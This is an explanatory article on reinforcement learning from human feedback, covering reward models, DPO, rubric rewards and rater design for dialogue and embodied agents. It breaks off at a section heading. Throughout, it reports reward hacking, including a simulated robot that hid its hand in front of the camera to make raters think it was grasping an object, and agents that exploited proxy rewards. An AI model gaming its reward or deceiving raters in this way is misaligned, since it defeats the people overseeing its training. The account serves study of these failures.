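# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: from dialogue agents to embodied agents

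## Human feedback as a training signal, for agents that talk and agents that act

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system to do what people judge to be better. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, and a second neural network learns to predict their choices. The system then learns to behave in ways that this network scores highly. RLHF is best known from chatbots such as ChatGPT, but its first modern demonstrations involved simulated robots and video games. Researchers now also apply it to agents in virtual worlds and to physical robots.

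A dialogue agent, such as a chatbot, exchanges text with a person in turns. An embodied agent perceives and acts through a body, which may be a real robot arm or a figure in a simulated room.

Reinforcement learning, the older technique that RLHF builds on, is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action chosen by a model called the policy. For a dialogue agent the policy is the language model itself, and for a robot it is the network that turns camera images into movements. A reward is a number that scores what happened at a step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one episode, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. In chess the reward is easy to supply because the rules determine who won, but most things people want done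 have no rules that define success.

### Goals that resist a formula

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward has to be computed from the robot's sensors but it is unclear how. Suppose a programmer rewards the robot for each crumb that disappears from the camera image. The robot then earns as much for sweeping the crumbs onto the floor or covering them with a napkin as for wiping them up. Penalties are just as hard to set. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats a remark from earlier work about how hard it is to decide how large the penalty should be for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

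Designers can make this problem worse by adding smaller rewards for progress. They add them because a robot rewarded only when the table is clean may never succeed by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that collect the intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to escape a penalty. Both are examples of reward hacking.

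In all these cases, a good reward function might exist even though people fail to find it. But Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward, the usual kind, which depends only on the current state and action. In their simplest example, an agent on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A reward based only on the current square and move cannot distinguish a left step in a steady walk to the left from a left step in the middle of a walk upwards.

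A case with two states shows why. The agent must take action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other, but it doesn't matter which state gets which action. For both arrangements to be optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state. But then taking action 1 in both states is also optimal, even though the task requires a different action in each.

Human feedback helps with the first difficulty but only sometimes with the second. A learned reward that scores one moment at a time is still a Markov reward, whoever supplied the judgements. The theorem therefore applies unless the network also takes earlier moments as input, as some do.

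Human feedback is useful as a training signal because people can often recognise what they want without being able to define it. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) gives the example of asking an agent to set a cup down near someone. There are many ways to phrase the request and to fulfil it, the colour of the cup is irrelevant, and "near" has no exact meaning, but someone watching can usually tell whether the agent has done it.

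Imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning, is another way around the problem. Engineers record people doing the task and train the policy to reproduce what they did. This requires people who can do the task, which is difficult when the robot has many joints and is shaped very differently from a human. Kaufmann and colleagues add that imitators struggle to outperform their demonstrators, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Many projects start with imitation and then train on human feedback.

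### The loop

Why not let a person hand out the rewards directly? Christiano and colleagues ruled this out on cost. Modern reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and somebody would have to judge all of it. So a network stands in for the person most of the time, and the work goes round in a cycle:

1. A starting policy produces some behaviour. It may act at random, as the 2017 agents did, or it may already be competent from imitation learning, as language models usually are at this point.
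2. Raters, the people who judge the output, look at samples. A rater's choice of the better of two outputs is a comparison.
3. A separate network, the reward model, trains to predict the raters' judgements by giving the outputs they like higher scores. The usual assumption linking scores to choices, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a wider gap in score makes the preference more certain.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that the reward model's score goes up. Nobody has to watch this stage, and it is where nearly all the experience accumulates.
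5. The changed policy does things that the reward model has never scored before. Raters judge fresh samples, the reward model trains again, and the cycle repeats.

Raters do not have to be able to do the task. They can also compare behaviors instead of scoring them, which helps because Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

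### From simulated robots to text

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. The name RLHF came into use about a decade later. In 2017, Christiano's team, drawn from OpenAI and DeepMind, made the method work with deep neural networks, on tasks much more complex than earlier groups had managed.

In their main test, the team hid the existing reward function from the agent in eight control tasks in a physics simulator and seven Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, they picked the better clip, called a tie, or declined to compare, which typically took three to five seconds. Several reward models were trained in parallel, and the system sent contractors the pairs on which those models disagreed most.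 The team also removed the rule that ends an episode when a robot falls over, because the ending would have revealed part of the goal.

With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots nearly matched agents that trained on the true reward. Atari was harder, though 5,500 comparisons still brought substantial learning in most games. In *Qbert* the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, human feedback worked better than the same kind of training on the real score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, long before the agent could pass cars reliably. Raters spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each experiment and judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. The researchers estimated that 5,000 judgements for an Atari run would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared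 with roughly $25 for computing. The evidence is somewhat thin, because each human-feedback curve comes from a single run and one of the researchers did the rating on two of the robot tasks.

The backflip was a different sort of test because the simulator had no reward for it. Members of the team compared clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, 900 times in under an hour. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat the flip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but they thought the resulting flip was less elegant. This was one trick, judged by the people who built the system. It shows that an hour of human comparisons can replace a hand-written reward, but not how often this would work.

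Two failures occurred in the same project. In one experiment, a program replaced the human raters and chose whichever clip earned more of the true reward. It gave all its feedback at the start, so step 5 of the loop never happened. The reward model captured only part of the goal, and in *Pong* the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to very long volleys. In the other failure, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which made human raters think it was holding the object. OpenAI addressed this by drawing lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

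Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the loop to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using OpenAI's GPT-2. They used 5,000 comparisons to teach it a style of writing and 60,000 to teach it to summarise. They also added a KL penalty, which penalised the policy for moving its outputs away from those of the starting model. The style results were good. The summarisers mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which raters liked, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check.

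In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models and trained their raters more carefully. With 64,832 comparisons, mostly of summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a model whose summaries raters preferred to those written by the original posters. Raters chose the summaries of their smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model over the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries.

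Then Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, widened the task from summaries to almost anything OpenAI's customers typed in. Their raters wrote example answers for the policy to imitate, then ranked its outputs to train a reward model. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the resulting InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. RLHF has since become one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is for tasks where a program can check the result.

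The method was thus first used on simulated bodies and later on text. Applying it to embodied agents today returns it to controlling bodies, but these bodies and their surroundings are far more complicated than Hopper's.

### How the two kinds of agent differ

| | Dialogue agent | Embodied agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The conversation so far | Camera images, often with an instruction and readings from the body |
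| What an action is | A word or piece of a word, though training usually scores the whole reply | A movement command at each step, sometimes speech as well |
| Length of a training episode | Usually one prompt and one reply | Many steps, over seconds or minutes |
| Replaying a situation | Easy: send the same prompt again | Partly possible in a simulator, laborious on a real robot |
| Undoing a mistake | Discard the reply, unless a user has already acted on it | Reset the simulator; in the physical world, often impossible |

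Raters can compare two outputs most easily when both respond to the same situation, so it matters whether a situation can be replayed. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine replies to a single prompt. The Interactive Agents Team, working with five-minute episodes in a simulated house, could restore the furniture and play back a person's recorded instructions, but an agent that asked what the person meant would get no answer. With a physical robot, someone has to put the objects back before each new attempt. *ALOE* (2026) presents a training method for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that use a pretrained vision-language model to turn images and an instruction into actions. Its real-world runs still rely on human supervision, and automated resets remain future work.

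The table makes dialogue look slightly simpler than it is. A real conversation has many turns, and each reply affects what the user writes next. Training treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode for convenience, which causes problems less often for dialogue agents than it would for a robot halfway through clearing a table.

### Three senses of "carrying over"

People who say that RLHF carries over to embodied agents may mean the training method, the lessons learned from using it, or the behaviour a dialogue model has already acquired. Evidence that one of these carries over is weak evidence that the others do.

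The training method has carried over if the same steps work on the new agent. The Interactive Agents Team started from a policy that imitated pairs of people playing together in the simulated house, gathered human judgements of its behaviour, fitted a reward model and ran reinforcement learning against it. The agent improved on imitation alone and reached just over 90% of the human success rate. The feedback format had to change, however, because two free-form episodes were too different to compare. Raters instead marked moments of progress and error within a single episode.

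The need for fresh feedback, seen in *Pong*, also applied to text generation, but not for every task. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser only on judgements of the starting model's output, it often wrote inaccurate summaries, and raters preferred a version trained with continuing feedback 71% of the time. On simpler style tasks, continuing feedback made no difference.

A model can keep trained behaviour in situations its training hardly covered. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English and little of it concerned code, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that it could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. A vision-language-action model may inherit a dialogue model's behaviour along with its weights, but training to decline a dangerous request in words may not stop it from moving a robot's arm to carry out that request.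 InstructGPT's results all concern text, so they are not evidence either way.

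## How a reward model turns comparisons into scores

Raters choose between two replies, but a reward model has to score each reply on its own. Most reward models convert these choices into scores using an assumption that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

### From a choice to a probability

Suppose every reply has a positive strength, and the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B is A's share of their combined strength. A reply three times as strong as its rival then wins three comparisons in four. A neural network can output any number, negative ones included, so let it output a score r and define the strength as e^r. Dividing through by A's strength gives the Bradley–Terry model:

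P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the gap between the two scores appears on the right. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of a whole set of choices is a product, taking the logarithm turns it into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into something to minimise. Each comparison then contributes

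loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

where the logarithms are natural ones. Some values:

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scored reply | Gap in Elo points | Loss if the rater agrees | Loss if the rater disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 695 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

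Elo is the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) convert one unit of reward model score to about 174 Elo points in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account of RLHF at the AI company Anthropic. They treat win rates, Elo ratings and reward model scores as three ways of expressing the same quantity.

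The last two columns of the table show why the scores don't keep moving apart until every prediction is certain. Take a pair of replies on which 73% of raters prefer A. With a gap of 1, the average loss is 0.73 × 0.31 + 0.27 × 1.31, or about 0.58. Widening the gap to 4 makes the loss tiny for the raters who agree, but the loss for each of the 27% who disagree rises to 4.02, and the average rises to 1.09. With a gap of 0, the average is 0.69. The average loss is lowest at a gap of 1, where the predicted percentage matches the real one. Disagreement among raters is therefore useful, because it determines how far apart two scores should be.

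In practice, two raters seldom judge the same pair, so the network has to combine evidence from similar pairs. Researchers have to test how well its percentages match people's choices.

### Preferences that no single score can hold

Because a reward model gives each reply a single score, it must rank all replies in one order. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, and the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. For example, if each of those gaps is 2 points, A scores 4 points above C, which implies a 98% preference for A. Bai and colleagues expected the real preference to be weaker.

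Some preferences are circular, so no single ranking can fit them all. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests reward models on datasets built this way, for example by preferring the more honest reply in one kind of pair, the more truthful in another and the more helpful in a third, so that each quality beats one and loses to another. Bradley–Terry reward models correctly predicted between 50% and 63% of these choices, where guessing would get 50%. A single score can match at most two of the three preferences in each circle, so its accuracy can't exceed about two-thirds. A model that represented each reply by several numbers predicted every choice correctly. Because the datasets were made circular on purpose, the result shows a limit of single scores but not how often raters' preferences are circular.

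### Scores from different prompts

Nearly every comparison in a dialogue dataset is between two replies to the same prompt, so the data provide little basis for comparing scores across prompts. Suppose a reward model gives two limericks scores of 3 and 2, and two answers to a tax question scores of 0 and −1. Adding 10 to both tax scores leaves the gap between them at 1, so the predicted probabilities and the loss don't change. The raters' choices fit both sets of scores equally well, so they provide no grounds for saying that the limericks are better as limericks than the tax answers are as tax answers.

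In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent functions predict the same preferences. Equivalent functions also lead to the same optimal policy when training includes a KL penalty, because giving every reply to a prompt the same bonus doesn't favor any reply over another.

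Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the model's predictions, but multiplying them does. Doubling all the scores would turn a 73% prediction into 88%, which would no longer match the data. A gap of 1 between two scores therefore means the same thing for limericks and for tax questions, even though a score of 1 does not.

The offset that a reward model adds to all its scores for a given prompt depends on how the network happens to generalise. The offsets aren't random, because the same weights score every prompt, but no rater has checked them. The scores are therefore safe for choosing the best of several replies to one prompt, but much less safe for filtering a dataset to replies that score above 2, or for concluding from a low average that a chatbot is worse at cookery than at history.

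Scores from two reward models can't be compared directly, because each model has its own zero. To correct for this, Bai and colleagues scored several thousand held-out samples with each model and subtracted that model's average. This removes one constant per model but leaves any offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. Offsets don't change the ideal policy in reinforcement learning, but Rafailov and colleagues point out that they can make the training signal noisy enough that learning becomes unstable. Some earlier projects therefore subtracted the score of a human-written reply to the same prompt.

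### Building the network

A reward model for dialogue usually starts as a language model, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the language model's final layer produces one number for every token in its vocabulary, to predict which comes next. Engineers replace that layer with a "scalar head", a small layer that outputs a single number. They keep the earlier layers, along with what the network has learned about grammar, facts and tone.

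The score comes from the last position in the reply because, in this kind of network, only that position has access to the whole text. Bai and colleagues added a special marker to the end of each sample and took the score there. Their network read the entire conversation but scored only the final reply. Each training step scores the chosen and rejected replies, computes the loss from those two scores, and adjusts the weights to widen or narrow the gap between the scores.

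A language model already assigns a probability to every reply, so it could learn to score replies without a new kind of output, by giving good ones a higher probability. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic's preceding paper, compared models trained this way, by imitating good examples, with models trained on comparisons. The two ranked new samples about equally well when the task was to tell right from wrong, such as whether code passes its tests. Training on comparisons did far better when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, and its lead grew with model size. The paper's explanation is that a model trained by imitation must either learn from only the very best examples, which are few, or learn to copy mediocre ones too.

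The same paper introduced an extra stage, in which the network trained on millions of ready-made comparisons from the web before training on any ratings by hired workers. These comparisons came from answers on Stack Exchange, comments on Reddit, and Wikipedia passages before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism. The network then needed fewer human comparisons to reach a given accuracy, even on subjects that had little to do with the web data. Converting the rankings into good-or-bad labels worked better than keeping them. The researchers suspected this was because the network would otherwise have to unlearn the websites' particular preferences.

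Bai and colleagues built their 2022 reward models this way, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each went through ordinary language training, then the web comparisons, then the human ones, and saw the data only once at each stage so that it would not memorise it. On helpfulness, the team summarised the results in a formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 100 billion) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

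Here P is the number of parameters, D is the number of comparisons, and accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons in which the rater's choice got the higher score. Doubling the data adds about one percentage point of accuracy, and doubling the model size adds half a point. Each further gain of that size requires another doubling. The formula does not apply everywhere. On the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and the team had no firm explanation.

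### Sparrow: one model for preference, one for rules

Anthropic's design combines everything a rater cares about into one number. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web and show its evidence. Sparrow used one reward model to predict what raters liked and another to predict whether a reply broke a rule. Both started from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The team trained only Chinchilla's top 16 layers and froze the other 64, so the chatbot and its reward models could share most of their weights in memory.

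The preference model extends Bradley–Terry to comparisons with several options, where each reply's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. To every comparison the team added a distractor, a reply taken at random from some other conversation. Without distractors, a model sees only replies that at least attempt to answer the question, and has little reason to learn that an irrelevant one is worse. The training loss had three parts:

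total loss = α × (evidence loss) + (1 − α) × (comparison loss) + β × (sum of the scores)²

The evidence loss came from a side task, predicting whether raters had found an answer plausible and supported by its source. Glaese and colleagues found that training on this task also improved the preference predictions. The last term pulls the average score in each comparison towards zero, which fixes the free offset by convention. When raters marked every option as bad, the team trained the model as if an extra reply, with a score fixed at 0, had won. Because of these ratings, a score below zero means that raters would reject the reply even if the alternatives were no better.

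Sparrow's rule model kept its language output instead of using a scalar head. Its input was a conversation followed by a question asking whether Sparrow had followed a certain rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and its score was the probability it gave to the answer "Yes". Because the rule is part of the prompt, one network can handle all 23 of Sparrow's rules, and developers can add another without changing the network, though it may not judge the new rule well. The rule comes after the conversation, so the network can process the conversation once and reuse that work for every rule.

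Its training data was uneven, with 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming to have feelings and 284 for the one on sexual aggression, partly because the team limited how much upsetting material raters would see. But raters judged whether a single conversation broke a rule, without comparing it to another, so a probability of 0.9 means the same thing from one prompt to the next, unlike a preference score.

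To answer a user, Sparrow could draft eight replies, four of them based on search results, and send the one with the highest combined score:

combined score = [e^R / (e^R + e^R̄)] × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

R is the reply's preference score, R̄ is the average preference score on a held-out set, and each p is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. The first factor uses the Bradley–Terry formula again to give the probability that this reply would be preferred to an average one. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

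Suppose there are three rules. A charming reply has a preference score 1 above average but probably breaks one rule, with rule probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.2. Its combined score is 0.73 × 0.57, or 0.41. A duller reply with an average preference score and 0.95 on every rule scores higher, at 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.48. With 23 rules, the same likely violation reduces the second factor only from 0.95 to 0.89, and the charming reply scores higher, at 0.65 to the duller reply's 0.48. Averaging over many rules dilutes a serious breach of one, so a designer who regards some rules as absolute would need a different formula, such as one that uses the lowest probability.

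### A reward model inside the policy

The offset makes scores incomparable across prompts, but it also allowed Rafailov and colleagues to remove the separate reward model, in a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Start with what reinforcement learning is trying to achieve. For a prompt x, it looks for a policy π whose replies y have the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

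where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Now define a new policy that takes the starting model's probabilities and tilts them towards high-scoring replies:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the policy that maximizes the objective.

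This was already known, but it was of little practical help, because computing Z(x) means adding up every reply that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

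loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Here σ is the logistic function, and β log(π/π₀) is the implicit reward, which is higher the more training has raised a reply's probability. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen reply and halving that of the rejected one produces a reward gap of 0.14, or a predicted preference of 53%. A gap of 1 requires the ratio of their probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000. Because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, making each token of a 100-token reply about 10% more likely is nearly enough.

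Training no longer requires sampling from the policy, and it needs two networks, while standard RLHF may need four. It also gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward misorders more badly. When the researchers removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

They tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm then standard in RLHF. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. The evidence for dialogue is less direct because the PPO-trained chatbot they found did no better than a model without that training. They instead compared DPO with using a reward model to pick the best of 128 replies, and DPO did about as well or better.

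DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it can't represent circular preferences either. In its basic form, it also learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO uses a separate reward model that can score the policy's new replies, including replies to prompts that no rater has seen. The initial evidence suggested that DPO lost little by not having a separate reward model. When summarisers trained on Reddit posts were tested on news articles, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

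### Reward models that write before they score

A scalar head outputs only a number, but many reward models from 2025 and 2026 keep the language output and give their judgement in words. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, divides these generative reward models into those that take a score from the probability of a particular token, as Sparrow's rule model did, and those that write a critique. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers first prompted a chatbot to act as judge, then trained judges on example critiques or with DPO, and most recently used reinforcement learning. In this last method, the judge writes a critique and gives a verdict, and it receives a reward if the verdict matches the human rater's.

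*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The model was trained to write a list of principles that suit the question, use them to criticise each reply, and then score the replies from 1 to 10. During training, it received a reward of +1 if the reply that people preferred got the highest score, and −1 otherwise.

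A reward model that writes a critique before scoring can make its scores more accurate by using more computing time. A scalar model gives the same response the same score every time, but DeepSeek-GRM writes different principles on each run. Its developers therefore sampled up to 32 judgements and added up the scores, which also gave a finer scale than the ten steps of a single judgement. Filtering out poor critiques with a small scalar model improved the results further. Liu and colleagues report that sampling and filtering in this way helped more than using a larger judge, in comparisons with models of up to 671 billion parameters.

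The principles help only when they are good. In a preliminary test on difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time with no principles, 75.9% with principles it wrote itself, and 77.8% with only those principles that had led to correct verdicts. For Gemma, a smaller open model, the figures were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%. Selecting the principles that worked required knowing the correct answers, so the last figure for each model is closer to an upper limit than to what a judge could achieve on new questions.

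Rewarding the verdict alone has a weakness. In mathematics, a wrong argument rarely arrives at the right answer. A judge that chooses between two replies is right half the time by guessing, and training then reinforces whatever critique came with the guess. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, addressed this with 12,000 comparisons for which people had also written critiques, alongside 48,000 that had only a verdict. From the written critiques they trained a helper model to list the points that a sound critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper marked each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and the judge's critique received the score

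q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e count the matched, missing and incorrect points. A critique with four matched, one missing and one incorrect scores 8/11, or 0.73. Getting a point wrong counts twice as much as leaving it out. The judge earned this credit only when its verdict was also right, since otherwise it could collect rewards for plausible critiques that led to the wrong choice.

Training a 4-billion-parameter judge with rewards for the verdict alone raised its average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 62.9% to 65.9%, while training with EnGRICH raised it to 69.2%. With a 12-billion-parameter judge, dropping the critique reward raised the share of correct verdicts that rested on unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%, according to GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues also used the 12-billion-parameter judges to train chatbots. On a test of following precise instructions, the chatbot's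 score fell from 84.8% to 83.7% with the verdict-only judge but rose to 87.1% with the EnGRICH judge. This training lasted only 100 steps, so it provides little evidence about what happens under heavier optimisation.

### Checklists as rewards

EnGRICH needs its lists of points only while the judge is in training. Another approach makes the list itself the reward. A rubric is a set of criteria for one particular prompt, each with a weight, and a language model checks which of them a reply meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, working from reference answers. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply satisfies:

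reward = (sum of the weights of satisfied criteria) / (sum of all weights)

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. For example, a question about chest pain might have one criterion of each type. A reply that tells the user to seek urgent care (essential), explains a medical term (optional) and doesn't guess at a diagnosis (pitfall), but doesn't ask about other symptoms (important), earns 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76.

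Rubric-based rewards include automatic checking as a special case, because a mathematics problem with a known answer can be graded using a rubric with one criterion. Dividing by the total weight of the criteria puts the scores for every prompt on the same scale from 0 to 1, but equally good replies can still score very differently under a strict rubric and a lenient one.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubric-based rewards and compared it with one trained on a judge's scores from 1 to 10, given without a rubric. The rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The smaller gain is probably more informative because the multiple-choice questions have fixed answers. HealthBench uses rubrics written by doctors, and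 the same model acted as judge in training and in testing, so the trained model may partly have learned what that judge rewards.

The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and letting it settle on one overall mark, which did better than adding up fixed weights. Using one generic list for every prompt did worse, because such a list misses what matters in a particular question. In a further test on HealthBench, the source of the rubric made a large difference:

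| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models could evidently write the criteria in place of people, but they wrote noticeably better ones when given a trusted answer. In this form of training, people supply knowledge of what a good answer contains and don't have to compare two replies.

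Later work makes the checking more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that code can check, such as whether a reply gives a particular time, from those that require a language model's judgement, such as whether a reply has the same meaning as a differently worded reference. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. It also covers rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument even when the final answer is right.

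*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the total as a proxy for what people want, because the policy's reward depends on how the checking model scores each criterion. A reply that only appears to meet a criterion gets the same reward as one that meets it.

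## Helpfulness and harmlessness: what people judge, and where the two conflict

A reward model can learn only from the judgements that developers collect, so what it learns depends on the question they ask raters. If they ask only which reply is better, each rater has to decide alone whether a clear answer about picking locks is better than a polite refusal. In 2022, projects at Anthropic and DeepMind split this question up. Anthropic asked raters about helpfulness and harmfulness separately but defined neither term, while DeepMind wrote rules for raters to apply.

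### Anthropic: two undefined words

Bai and colleagues mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. Raters chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, which offered two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice called red teaming, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. They then picked the more harmful reply. In both tasks, the conversation continued from the reply the rater picked, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

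| Where the replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling: the best of several replies, usually 16, according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| "Online" models trained with RLHF and replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

Although the models improved as the project went on, about 95% of the harmlessness comparisons came from the initial model.

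The team guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, so it selected raters by the quality of their conversations and did not check their judgments. At that point, about 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. When researchers judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Similar projects had reported higher agreement. The team suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward models also did worse on these comparisons than on the full test set.

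Raters knew that lying did not count as helpful, but the team did not expect them to check many facts. Raters often preferred replies with web links that did not work, probably without clicking them. The data therefore show how helpful replies seemed to raters.

### DeepMind: 23 rules and a source to check

Glaese and colleagues wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless, and they broke these goals down into 23 short rules.

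| Subject | Rules | One of them, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 7 | Do not claim to take actions in the real world |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | Do not make threats |
| Posing as a person | 4 | Do not pretend to have a body |
| Usefulness | 4 | Do not repeat yourself needlessly |
| Stereotypes | 2 | Do not show subtle bias against marginalised groups |
| Harm in general | 1 | Do not say anything that could be considered harmful |

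For the probing task, a rater received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and then marked whether Sparrow had. Each rule had to make sense on its own so that raters could grasp it quickly. The team based most of the harm rules on published classifications of harmful language, and consulted an in-house legal expert on medical, legal and financial advice. It wrote most of the usefulness rules after watching an earlier version of the chatbot fail.

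Splitting harm into specific rules improved both agreement between raters and automatic detection of harm. The team collected 538 conversations in which raters probed one specific rule and 540 in which they probed only the general rule against harm. The second group saw the specific rules as examples, but seldom tried to get financial advice. Other raters then judged all the conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they reached 0.53 when asked about specific harms and 0.37 when asked about harm in general. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, a classifier that read the rule along with the conversation ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general safety classifier trained on the same judgements.

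The general rule was still useful, because at least 19 of the 566 conversations that probed it revealed harms that no specific rule covered. These harms mostly involved giving out dangerous information or misleading people, and the researchers could have written new rules to cover them.

Sparrow also differed in showing raters its evidence, a passage of up to 500 characters from a Google search, beside the reply. In the usual comparison, raters saw four replies, two of them with evidence. Before choosing the best, they marked whether each reply was plausible and whether the passage, if there was one, supported it. This reduced the problem of the broken links, since raters could check a claim without doing their own research. But they could not tell from the passage whether the web page was reliable, and the team did not investigate this.

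### Evidence that the two conflict

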